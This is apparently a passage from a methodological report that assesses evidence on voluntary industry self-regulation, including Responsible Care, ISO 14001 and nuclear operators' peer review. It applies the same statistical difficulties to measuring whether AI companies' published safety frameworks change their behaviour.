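An evaluator who relied on the register would therefore have judged the program a success. The gap between reported and actual emissions does not show that joining made utilities pollute more, because participants tended to be large companies with spare capacity and growing demand, and their emissions would probably have risen anyway. Kim and Lyon found no significant effect of participation on carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. They showed that the register was a poor measure of emissions, and found no evidence that joining reduced emissions.

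At the EPA workshop, Lyon warned that the reports might still deter the government from acting by making it look as if the industry already had. In 2006 the Department of Energy changed its guidelines to require companies to report on their whole business.

### Accidents at chemical plants

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran chose an outcome that firms would find much harder to shape. Employers had to tell the federal workplace safety agency about any accident that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. The researchers combined these records with the TRI to follow 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. The plants had 304 such accidents, about 110 of them fatal.

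Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for other plants. The finding that the program reduced accidents therefore depends on the correction for which firms joined. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again paired an equation for whether a firm joined with one for whether a plant had an accident in a given year. They controlled for plant size, union membership, past safety inspections and fines, and how polluting the plant was.

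Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. As in their pollution study, they reasoned that firms already facing federal technology standards for these pollutants gave up less by joining. They argue that the share should not affect accidents directly. Firms control the pollutants by burning or absorbing them before they leave the plant, but prevent accidents with machine guards and by controlling pressure and heat. Separate agencies also enforce the two sets of rules. Lower exposure to the pollutants might improve workers' health, but only after many years, so it would hardly change the number of sudden deaths and injuries.

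This defense is reasonable but incomplete. Many hazardous air pollutants are also dangerous to handle, so firms that use more of them may have more accidents, which would lead the estimate to understate the program's benefit. The opposite bias is also possible. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act that introduced the technology standards also called for new rules on preventing chemical accidents. Firms with a high share of these pollutants may have faced more pressure under both parts of the law. If the safety rules reduced their accidents, the estimate would wrongly attribute some of that reduction to Responsible Care.

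The table shows the estimates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants per year. The middle row covers accidents that involved chemical leaks, high pressure, fires or explosions, and accidents in which inspectors found violations related to Responsible Care's codes.

| Type of accident | Without the program | With the program | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 69% |
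| Process accidents and those related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 86% |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 55% (not significant) |

The estimated reductions are large but imprecise, and those in the first two rows are significant only at the 10 percent level. If Responsible Care had covered every plant in the sample, the estimated reduction would be about 1.8 accidents per 100 plants. The 95 percent interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a reduction of about 4 accidents per 100 plants to an increase of 0.4.

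The table also contains an impossible result. The accidents in the middle row are a subset of those in the top row, yet the model estimates that without the program, members would have had 6.70 accidents in the subset and only 4.31 in total. This can happen because the model estimates each row separately and each counterfactual is uncertain. The contradiction is a good reason not to take the 69 or the 86 percent literally.

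The 2013 journal version of the study adds a second method, which matches members' plants with similar plants outside the program. The estimated reduction is 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants, so this estimate implies that the program prevented roughly 30 percent of the accidents they would otherwise have had. If members' plants were more dangerous in ways the data do not capture, the true reduction was larger. Both methods suggest that the program prevented accidents, but how many is very uncertain.

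### Why accidents might fall when pollution did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with the pollution results to differences in costs and returns. Cutting toxic releases usually takes capital investment, but safety can improve when senior managers pay attention to it and correct errors, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Fewer accidents also mean lower insurance costs and less legal liability.

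Responsible Care could get managers' attention through the reports that chief executives signed, the plants' own safety audits and pressure from other executives. A survey of crew members on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, taken weeks before its well blew out in 2010, shows what inattention can look like. About 46 percent felt that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. A code that makes executives ask about such fears could prevent accidents without any new equipment.

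The explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tests it directly. A direct test would check whether accidents fell most at firms where managers had paid the least attention to safety. The results may also differ partly because the two studies used different methods and instruments.

A program's effect is harder to measure when the outcome is rare. Members' plants had about 126 accidents in the 14 years of data. Even if their underlying risk were constant, chance alone could easily move that count up or down by 17 percent. Fatal accidents are the hardest for a firm to conceal, but members had only about 45 of them, and chance could easily move that count by about 29 percent. Correcting for which firms joined adds much more uncertainty.

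A researcher can get more data by counting less serious accidents, but these may have different causes from the serious ones. For example, better machine guards reduce injuries without making a runaway chemical reaction any less likely. The category of process accidents deals with part of this problem. Still, none of the plants had a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, so the study cannot show whether the program made one less likely.

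In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied accidents at 1,136 chemical plants between 1996 and 2010. They found no significant change in accidents at members' plants after Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory. Because accidents are so rare, a study of this size could miss a worthwhile effect.

### What researchers have scored at AI companies

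AI safety frameworks mainly address harms even rarer than chemical accidents, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. If ten developers each ran a 3 percent risk of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance that none of them caused one in five years would be about 22 percent. If frameworks halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 47 percent. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the frameworks had worked.

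Researchers have instead scored the companies on what they promise and publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on eight commitments that the US government first obtained in July 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of outside experts grade companies' safety practices more broadly for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

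| Scoring | What it covers | Main evidence | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no indicators | Companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 | Average 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks, 65 criteria | The text of the frameworks | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Published information and a survey of the companies | From C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |

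Like 33/50, the White House commitments were voluntary pledges that a government asked companies to sign, with no penalty for failing to follow through. Companies pledged to test models for dangerous uses, share information about risks and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point for an indicator when the company's own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. A zero could therefore mean that the company had not taken that step or had not published evidence of it.

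This matters most for security, where companies have good reasons to keep details private. Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, which the paper gives as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. The figures differ because Palantir has a score of zero in the text and a full score in the table. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking audio and images made by AI. Many companies got a full score because they made no models that generate audio or images and so had nothing to mark. The two people who scored the companies initially agreed on 76 percent of the individual scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

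Stelling and colleagues gave a framework more credit for saying that a company "will" do something than for saying that it "may consider" it, but they did not check whether the company followed through. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. They also did not judge the quality of the promised measures, so a company could score well even if it set a danger threshold far too high.

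A company's score depends heavily on what the scorer counts. In the SaferAI ranking by Stelling and colleagues, Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored a wider range of practices, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. G42, an Emirati company, came third in the SaferAI ranking, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

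The Future of Life Institute's index covers the widest range of practices and includes companies without a framework, but part of its evidence depends on companies' cooperation. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies did not answer the institute's survey until the previous edition. Ten of the 2026 edition's 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than any other category. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

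### Why a score is not an effect

These scores can show whether a company has published a clear policy or documented a promised practice, but not whether the commitment caused the company to do anything.

| Company | Practices without the commitment | Practices after committing | Score | Effect of committing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 24 | 80% | None |
| B | 6 | 12 | 40% | +20 percentage points |

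Company A has the better score, but only Company B changed its behavior. An evaluator who sees just the scores would think the commitment worked better at Company A.

Something like this probably happened with the White House commitments. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, and Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards such reports anyway. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be selection bias. Their automated search also covered documents going back to the start of 2023, six months before any company signed, so companies could earn points for things they had done before signing. The study scored only companies that had signed, so it had no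 non-members for comparison.

The AI Safety Index does include companies without frameworks, but comparing them with companies that have one would be partly circular. Safety frameworks are one of its graded categories, so a company can improve its grade by publishing one, even if it changes nothing else. A study of the effect of frameworks would have to leave out that category and any other indicator that gives credit for the document itself. It would also have to use the same indicators every year. An earlier edition had 33, so a change in a company's grade may partly reflect a change in the indicators.

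A company can also improve its record of keeping promises by promising less. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A developer that drops such a commitment can no longer break it, so a score based only on compliance could rise while the developer takes greater risks. An evaluator therefore has to judge every year's behavior against the same standard.

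Wang and colleagues propose that companies report regularly on how they have met their commitments, and in particular on whether those commitments changed their behavior. That is the right question, but companies have reasons to slant the answer, as utilities had when they chose hypothetical baselines.

Laws have begun to make disclosure less voluntary. Stelling and colleagues describe a California law, SB-53, that requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. But each developer still writes its own framework, so compliance can mean something different at every company. By contrast, under the TRI, which has its own faults, every plant reports pounds of the same chemicals.

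## Comparing programs with and without checks and penalties

In the 1990s, Responsible Care had no outside inspectors and expelled nobody, and studies found that joining did not make its members cleaner. Many researchers think this was because nothing stopped members from shirking. If so, programs with audits and penalties should work better than programs without them.

In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary programs, Potoski and Prakash (2013) distinguish what a program asks of its members from how it makes sure they comply. They list three kinds of check: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. They also give three explanations for shirking: some firms calculate that they can get away with it, some feel no social pressure to comply, and others, often small firms that joined because a customer insisted, lack the staff or knowledge to do what they promised. Audits and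 penalties may deter firms that expect to get away with shirking, but they do little to help firms that don't know how to comply.

### Who joins when a program expels members

Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared which firms joined four trade-association programs, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

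Antitrust law leaves trade associations few serious penalties besides expulsion, and a firm can avoid a lesser punishment by resigning. A dirty firm gains little by joining if it expects the association to inspect and expel it.

Lenox offers this explanation as speculation, and four programs are too few to test it. If two of the four had expelled members and expulsion made no difference, those two would still have the cleanest recruits one time in six by chance. The programs also covered different industries. An association whose members are mostly clean may find it easier to expel the occasional offender, in which case the clean membership explains the expulsions. Even if expulsion does keep dirty firms out, the clean firms that join may behave exactly as they would have outside the program.

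### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for environmental management systems. To be certified, a facility must set up procedures for choosing environmental goals and checking its progress, and an outside auditor must confirm that it has done so. The standard does not limit emissions, and the facility need not publish the audit. It is the most widely adopted voluntary environmental program in the world, with about 250,000 facilities in 155 countries by 2010.

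Two studies by Potoski and Prakash found that certification helped. *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others did. A companion article (2005) on nearly 3,700 facilities regulated under the same law found that certified facilities complied with it better than they would have without joining. The article allowed for each facility's earlier compliance and for the possibility that facilities with better prospects chose to join.

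By contrast, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) found that certification had a weak negative effect on improvement in emissions, according to a 2013 draft paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. King et al. see a certificate as a sign to customers and other outsiders that a facility is working on its management system, but not that its emissions are falling.

The draft also describes some earlier studies that favored ISO 14001 but had serious flaws. One surveyed only certified firms, so it had no uncertified firms to compare them with. In two others, the managers who answered questions about the program's benefits had probably helped decide to join it. The studies by Potoski and Prakash are more convincing because they used comparison groups and regulatory data.

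Neither side of this dispute has clearly isolated the effect of the audit. Potoski and Prakash compared certified facilities with all others, including many that had no environmental management system. A certified facility might do better because of its procedures, and might have done just as well without an audit. A better test would compare certified facilities with uncertified ones that run a similar system. There should be enough uncertified facilities for this, since *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* notes that the vast majority of facilities with all or part of such a system do not have it certified.

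The results for early adopters also suggest that selection matters. Toffel (2006) found that certified facilities reduced their toxic emissions more than others, but both he and Russo (2009) found that early adopters did better than later ones. Both suggest that environmental leaders move quickly when they see a chance to stand out. Later adopters had to satisfy auditors too, so audits alone do not easily explain the difference. Russo also found that emissions fell further the longer a facility had been certified, which would explain part of the early adopters' lead if the system takes years to work.

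### When Responsible Care introduced audits

Studying a program before and after it adds a check avoids some of these problems, because the industry and many of the members stay the same. Responsible Care, for example, began to require third-party certification in 2005.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes two surveys that suggest members were shirking. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign group, called 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, after the association had introduced peer reviews, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

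Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gave further reasons for the reform in 2006. Federal rules had caught up with the code, so by 2002 only 25 percent of it went beyond the law, down from 87 percent in 1988. Progress had leveled off in some areas. Outsiders were calling for independent oversight, and members argued intensely over whether to accept it. Andrew King writes in his article for the Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program.

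The association approved certification in June 2002. Members had to complete their first audits between 2005 and 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. Accredited auditing firms visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants. A company could choose the program's own standard or a version that combined it with ISO 14001. The auditors checked that the company had a working management system, but neither standard specified how much it had to cut its emissions.

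*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used difference-in-differences to test whether certification reduced pollution at 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010, taking 2005 as the start of certification. It found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions, and the result held across several kinds of model.

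A 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues shows how much the estimate depends on the unit of measurement. It covers 935 plants, 409 of them owned by member firms. Before certification, members' plants emitted an average of about 190,000 pounds of toxic chemicals a year into the air, and the other plants about 98,000. Afterwards, the averages were about 120,000 and 80,000 pounds. Members therefore cut far more in pounds, and the difference is statistically significant without adjustments. But when emissions are measured in logarithms, members' emissions fell slightly less, by about 46 percent compared with 50 percent at other plants.

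Members' larger size explains part of the contrast. If both groups had cut their average emissions by the 18 percent that non-members achieved, members would have cut about 17,000 pounds more per plant than non-members, even if certification had no effect. Using logarithms can also mislead, because it gives small plants as much weight as large ones, and in half of the observations of non-members' plants, emissions were below about 1,350 pounds a year.

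The main models in the draft give each plant and each year its own constant and control for factors such as inspections. When emissions are measured in pounds, certification is estimated to have reduced them by about 27,600 pounds per plant, or roughly 15 percent of members' earlier average. The 95 percent interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a cut of 57,500 pounds to an increase of 2,300. When emissions are measured in logarithms, the estimate is a 5 percent increase, with an interval from a 12 percent cut to a 26 percent increase. These results do not support a large proportional benefit at the typical plant, but they are consistent with a moderate one.

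### Why the effect might have come late

The draft also estimates a separate effect for each year. The table adds up the published coefficients and converts them from logarithms to percentages.

| Year | Estimated effect of certification on emissions |
|---|---|
| 2005 | +10% |
| 2006 | +22% |
| 2007 | +24% |
| 2008 | +2% |
| 2009 | −10% |
| 2010 | −12% |

Vidovic and colleagues suggest that the benefits of certification may have grown over time. Their estimates for 2009 and 2010 differ significantly from the estimate for 2005, but members were emitting slightly more than expected in 2005. The published tests compare each year with 2005, so they do not show whether the 10 and 12 percent cuts differ significantly from zero.

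A delayed effect is plausible, because many companies may not have completed an audit until 2007. The analysis counts all certified members as treated from 2005, so the early years include plants whose owners had not yet passed an audit. Companies had also known since 2002 that audits were coming. If some prepared by cutting emissions before 2005, those cuts are part of the baseline and make certification look less effective.

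The recession could also explain why members' emissions fell more than nonmembers'. Chemical production fell sharply in 2008 and 2009, and the draft does not control for each plant's output. The year constants remove any fall that affected all plants equally, but members were more likely to make basic chemicals and less likely to make paint or pesticides. If demand for basic chemicals fell more, members' emissions would have fallen more even without audits.

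Vidovic and colleagues also tried to correct for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. One correction barely changed the results. Another used instrumental variables, based partly on the number and emissions of a firm's other plants, and one of its models estimated that certification had cut emissions in 2005 by 7.1 million pounds per plant. That is impossible, because members' plants emitted an average of only about 162,000 pounds a year over the whole period. The corresponding model in logarithms gave an interval so wide that it is consistent with almost any effect. In the draft, at least, the instrumental-variable results neither support nor undermine the main finding.

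The estimates may also miss one benefit of audits. The draft counts a firm as a member only if it obtained a certificate, and leaves out plants that moved between member and non-member firms. A company that quit to avoid an audit would therefore not count as a member. If many poor performers quit, certification would have made membership a more reliable sign of good performance, even though the remaining firms did not reduce their pollution.

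The reform included the new management system and security rules as well as certification, so a comparison of the years before and after 2005 cannot separate the effect of certification from the effects of the other changes.

### Why the results differ from those for ISO 14001

Responsible Care's audits were much like those for ISO 14001, yet Potoski and Prakash found benefits from ISO 14001 and Vidovic and colleagues found none from Responsible Care. One reason may be that facilities chose to adopt ISO 14001, whereas firms had to be certified under Responsible Care to stay in the trade association. Managers who seek certification may already intend to improve, but if it is required, they may do only enough to pass.

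The studies also estimated different effects. Potoski and Prakash estimated the effect of having the whole system and its audit, compared with having no certificate. Vidovic and colleagues estimated the effect of adding certification to a program that members already belonged to. For pollution, the earlier studies found no benefit from better management in the 1990s, so it is hard to believe that firms had already gained most of the benefit by then, leaving little for an audit in 2005 to add.

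Another possibility is that the program's standard was too weak. Auditors can catch a company without a working management system, but a company that is allowed to set modest goals can pass every audit while its emissions stay high. In that case, more inspections would not have helped much. However, ISO 14001 also lets facilities set their own goals, so a weak standard cannot by itself explain why the results differ.

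### Accidents after certification

Li and colleagues found no significant effect of certification on accidents either. In their longer draft, which covered 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in work-related accidents overall, in accidents that involved violations of safety codes, or in fatal accidents.

The draft suggests that certification helps where a program is failing and adds little where it is already working, which is reasonable but not supported by these studies. Responsible Care seemed to have prevented accidents in the 1990s without auditors, so there was less left to fix. For pollution, where the program had failed, the draft cites a 2013 draft as evidence that members reduced emissions more than other firms after certification. But the 2013 draft found no robust reduction, and neither did the published version six years later.

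Li and colleagues also tested whether membership itself still reduced accidents, using a method like Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's on data from 1995 to 2010. Membership no longer had a significant effect. They suggest that the program may have helped mainly in its early years, or that other chemical companies had caught up by copying members' safety practices. In the second case, the program would still be beneficial, but a comparison of members with nonmembers would miss the benefit because both groups share it.

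### Programs that relied on members' word

Other programs without outside audits have mixed records. Sustainable Slopes, a program for American ski resorts, relied on participants to monitor themselves. According to Li and colleagues' draft, Rivera, de Leon and Koerber (2006) examined the program after five years and found no evidence that participants performed better than other resorts. This finding is consistent with the argument for outside checks, but it doesn't prove that the program had no effect.

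Climate Wise was an EPA program that offered manufacturers technical help and publicity for reducing greenhouse gas emissions and let them decide how to do it. Morgenstern and colleagues used confidential census data to compare participants' spending on fuel and electricity with that of similar firms, and did the same for firms in the Department of Energy's voluntary register. Utilities had made themselves look better in their reports to that register, but firms could not do this with the census figures.

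Resources (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, concluded that programs of this kind appear able to cut energy use or carbon dioxide emissions by about 5 percent at most. It added that incentives had little effect on how much each participant did but a large effect on how many firms took part. Some programs with generous incentives and few barriers enrolled almost everyone eligible. A program with modest effects on each member can therefore matter if it reaches most of an industry.

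Potoski and Prakash see the opposite problem in strict programs, which may attract fewer members because they cost more. Suppose a strict program covers firms that produce 20 percent of an industry's emissions and leads them to cut their emissions by 10 percent, which lowers the industry's total by 2 percent. A looser program that covers 70 percent of emissions and leads its members to cut theirs by 4 percent lowers the total by 2.8 percent. An evaluator who looks only at the effect on members would prefer the strict program, although the looser one reduces total emissions more.

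The studies of voluntary programs do not divide neatly according to whether outsiders checked on members.

| | Found a benefit | Found no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside audits** | ISO 14001: Potoski and Prakash; Toffel | ISO 14001: King, Lenox and Terlaak. Responsible Care after 2005: Vidovic and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| **No outside audits** | 33/50: Khanna and Damon; Bi and Khanna. Responsible Care, accidents: Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 33/50: Vidovic and Khanna. Responsible Care, pollution: King and Lenox; Gamper-Rabindran and Finger. Sustainable Slopes: Rivera and colleagues |

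The positive results for 33/50 are disputed, and those for accidents are imprecise. If any of them is right, though, a program can work without outside audits. 33/50 had no disclosure rules of its own, but it had some of the benefits of disclosure because its participants' releases were already public.

### Nuclear power operators

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. The institute's plant inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies and report their findings to senior executives. The executives therefore face pressure from people who understand the work and whose own businesses would suffer from another accident.

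Researchers often cite the institute as a success, and Lenox lists nuclear safety among his examples of self-regulation that worked. But Rees (1994), as cited in Li and colleagues' draft, argued that the institute succeeded because the government regulator could punish operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a company or order a plant to shut down, so an executive who ignored the institute's inspectors risked those penalties as well as embarrassment in front of colleagues.

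Every US nuclear operator joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Careless companies therefore could not gain an advantage by staying out, but researchers also have no non-members to compare with members. Comparing safety before and after 1979 doesn't isolate the institute's effect, because the accident also frightened operators and led the government to tighten its rules, and both would probably have made plants safer without the institute. Plants in other countries are a poor comparison group because they have different regulators and often different reactor designs.

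Case studies can still show how the institute influenced a particular plant. A researcher can trace whether inspectors found a problem, whether managers fixed it, and whether they did so before the government intervened. But case studies cannot establish how many accidents the institute prevented across the industry, or whether peer inspections would have worked without the threat from the regulator.

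### Pooling the evidence

Because any one study covers few programs, researchers have tried combining many studies. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, pooled 103 studies of 23 programs and assessed each program's governance quality, meaning how rigorous its internal rules and procedures were. They found that participants in better-governed programs did better both environmentally and financially.

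This is broader evidence for the value of checks than any comparison of two programs, but the 103 studies are not 103 independent tests. The comparison rests mainly on the 23 programs, because governance differs between programs, and several studies of the same program add little information about the effect of its rules. Pooling the studies also does not remove a bias they share. If participants in strict programs were already improving faster, averaging dozens of studies that failed to correct for this would produce a precise but misleading estimate.

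Strictness may itself affect which firms join. *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?* (Tashman, Flankova and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by largely the same team, argues that strict, enforceable standards make a program more effective and legitimate but also more expensive to adopt. A firm that can already meet the standards pays less to join and gets the same recognition, so strict programs may attract firms that would have performed well anyway.

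A contrast between two programs consequently mixes several things:

**difference in estimated effects = effect of the checks + differences in members, standards and regulation + differences in the studies' biases**

Suppose studies find that an audited program cut its members' emissions by 12 percent and an unaudited one by 4 percent. Of the 8-point gap, 3 points might come from a more demanding standard, 2 from a stricter government regulator and 2 from better firms choosing the audited program. The audits would then account for only 1 point. The published estimates would still be 12 and 4 percent if the audits accounted for all 8 points.

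For goods such as coffee and timber, certification alone is not enough to predict environmental or social results. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification*, a review from Resources for the Future, found 37 relevant studies, but only 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Six of the 14 found environmental or social benefits. The other eight are evidence against assuming that a certificate makes a producer behave better, though they do not prove that certification failed.

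A program can produce better evidence by varying its checks at random among its members. The chemical association gave its members three years to complete their first audits. If it had chosen at random which companies went first, researchers could have compared companies audited in 2005 with those still waiting in 2006, using the releases that both groups had to report by law. Both groups would have belonged to the same industry, followed the same code and faced the same federal regulators. Some companies might have started to improve before their audits, so the comparison could have understated the full effect, but it would have shown what the auditors' visits added.

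## Using the same estimation methods on AI safety frameworks

Twelve AI developers have published a safety framework, and seven of them did so within the same two weeks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions up to September 2026. The table shows when each developer published its first framework and its most recent one.

| Developer | First framework | Latest version | Number of versions |
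|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 19, 2023 | July 8, 2026 | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 18, 2023 | April 15, 2025 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | May 17, 2024 | April 17, 2026 | 4 |
| Naver | June 17, 2024 | July 7, 2026 | 2 |
| Magic | July 2, 2024 | Same | 1 |
| Meta | February 3, 2025 | April 7, 2026 | 2 |
| G42 | February 6, 2025 | Same | 1 |
| Microsoft | February 8, 2025 | February 2026 | 2 |
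| Amazon | February 9, 2025 | Same | 1 |
| xAI | February 10, 2025 (draft) | June 30, 2026 | 5 |
| Cohere | February 11, 2025 | Same | 1 |
| NVIDIA | February 17, 2025 | Same | 1 |

The seven developers shared a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also keeps a list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes six companies that made the promise but had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that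 runs on its devices.

In a footnote to their study of Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warned that almost all firms in other concentrated industries typically adopt a self-regulation program at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. Their own sample of 1,523 firms included between 126 and 142 members, so they had many non-members for comparison. All the leading American AI developers have now adopted safety frameworks, so there are no non-adopters among them to compare.

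New adopters are unlikely to help much, because California's SB-53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it since January 2026. The law covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, according to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). If a company of that size now publishes its first framework, an evaluator would be measuring the effect of the law rather than of a voluntary commitment.

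Adoption also means different things at different companies. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting a model's development. Some frameworks changed soon after they were published. By March 28, 2025, less than eight weeks after publishing its framework, Meta had replaced the file with one that no longer covered models that match but do not exceed the most capable ones. Zhu found that the new file kept the same version number, so an evaluator who relied on version numbers would miss the change.

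### Comparing each developer with itself

Fixed-effects estimates require outcome data from before adoption. Researchers could reconstruct a simple outcome from old documents, such as the share of a developer's major models for which it published dangerous-capability tests at release, even though no public register exists. But Anthropic had released only a few models before it adopted its framework in September 2023, so its baseline would be very short. Developers that adopted frameworks in 2025 have longer baselines.

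The main problem is that models were rapidly becoming more capable, and a longer baseline would not solve it. A developer has little reason to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon if the model can barely explain the chemistry. Once the model can explain it, a careful developer might start testing with or without a framework. A constant for each developer would not remove this effect of better models. The White House commitments add to the difficulty because, two months before the first framework, companies had already promised to test for dangerous uses.

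Researchers could add a constant for each year, but if seven developers began publishing tests in 2025 because of their frameworks, the constant for 2025 would absorb much of that effect. King and Lenox's fixed-effects estimates were imprecise because few chemical firms changed their membership. Most AI developers have adopted a framework, but they did so at about the same time, so researchers need developers without one to estimate what would have happened in 2025 anyway.

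### Finding comparable developers without a framework

The six companies on METR's list are the obvious comparison group for a difference-in-differences study, but all six promised in the Seoul commitments to manage severe risks, so some may have changed their practices without publishing a framework. They also differ from the adopters. Three are Chinese companies under different regulations, the Technology Innovation Institute is a government-backed research center in Abu Dhabi, and Inflection AI lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

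A more basic difficulty is that many of the actions in frameworks are if-then commitments, which take effect only when a model reaches a certain level of capability (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Suppose leading developers add six safeguards between 2024 and 2026, while smaller developers without frameworks add two. Difference-in-differences would attribute four of the six to the frameworks. But if only the leading developers' models had become capable of serious cyberattacks, those developers might have added all six safeguards without frameworks.

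The comparison group would therefore have to include developers whose models became dangerous at about the same time as the adopters' models. DeepSeek, a non-adopter, comes closer to this than most. But it lets anyone download its models, so it cannot use safeguards that depend on controlling access. Spillovers are also likely, because non-adopters can copy published frameworks and METR offers them sample drafts.

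Researchers could instead compare adopters with one another. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, eight had conditions for halting development, and those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not. If the eight companies with conditions halted more often, the conditions might be the reason, but a company that is willing to halt is also more likely to put that in writing. Halts are rare, so most of the twelve companies might have none to compare.

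### What so few developers can show

If researchers found ten comparable developers, nine with a framework and one without, they could use a permutation test, which compares the observed result with every result that chance could have produced. The test assumes that each developer was equally likely to be the one without a framework. If frameworks make no difference, the non-adopter then has a one in ten chance of having the worst safety record. The one-sided p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/10, which is above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance, no matter how bad the non-adopter's record is.

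In general, when there are no ties,

**smallest possible p-value = 1 ÷ number of ways to choose the non-adopters**

| Developers | Non-adopters | Ways to choose them | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 3 | 220 | 0.005 |
| 18 | 6 | 18,564 | 0.00005 |

With three non-adopters among twelve developers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/220, which requires the non-adopters to have the three worst records. A less extreme result can still be significant. If researchers rank the developers from 1 (worst) to 12 (best), the p-value is 0.05 or less when the non-adopters' ranks add up to 10 or less, as they do if the non-adopters rank 1, 2 and 7.

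The bottom row uses the actual numbers, twelve adopters and six companies that promised a framework but did not publish one. Eighteen developers are enough to produce a very small p-value. The test's weakness is that it assumes all eighteen were equally likely to adopt. If the six non-adopters have the worst records because they employ fewer safety researchers, the p-value will be 0.00005 even if frameworks had no effect.

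Zhu ran a test of this kind on eight revised frameworks to see whether readers identified more of the changes when developers explained them in itemized lists (five revisions) rather than in prose (three). There are 56 ways to divide eight revisions into groups of five and three, so the p-value could not have been lower than about 0.02. It was 0.13, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

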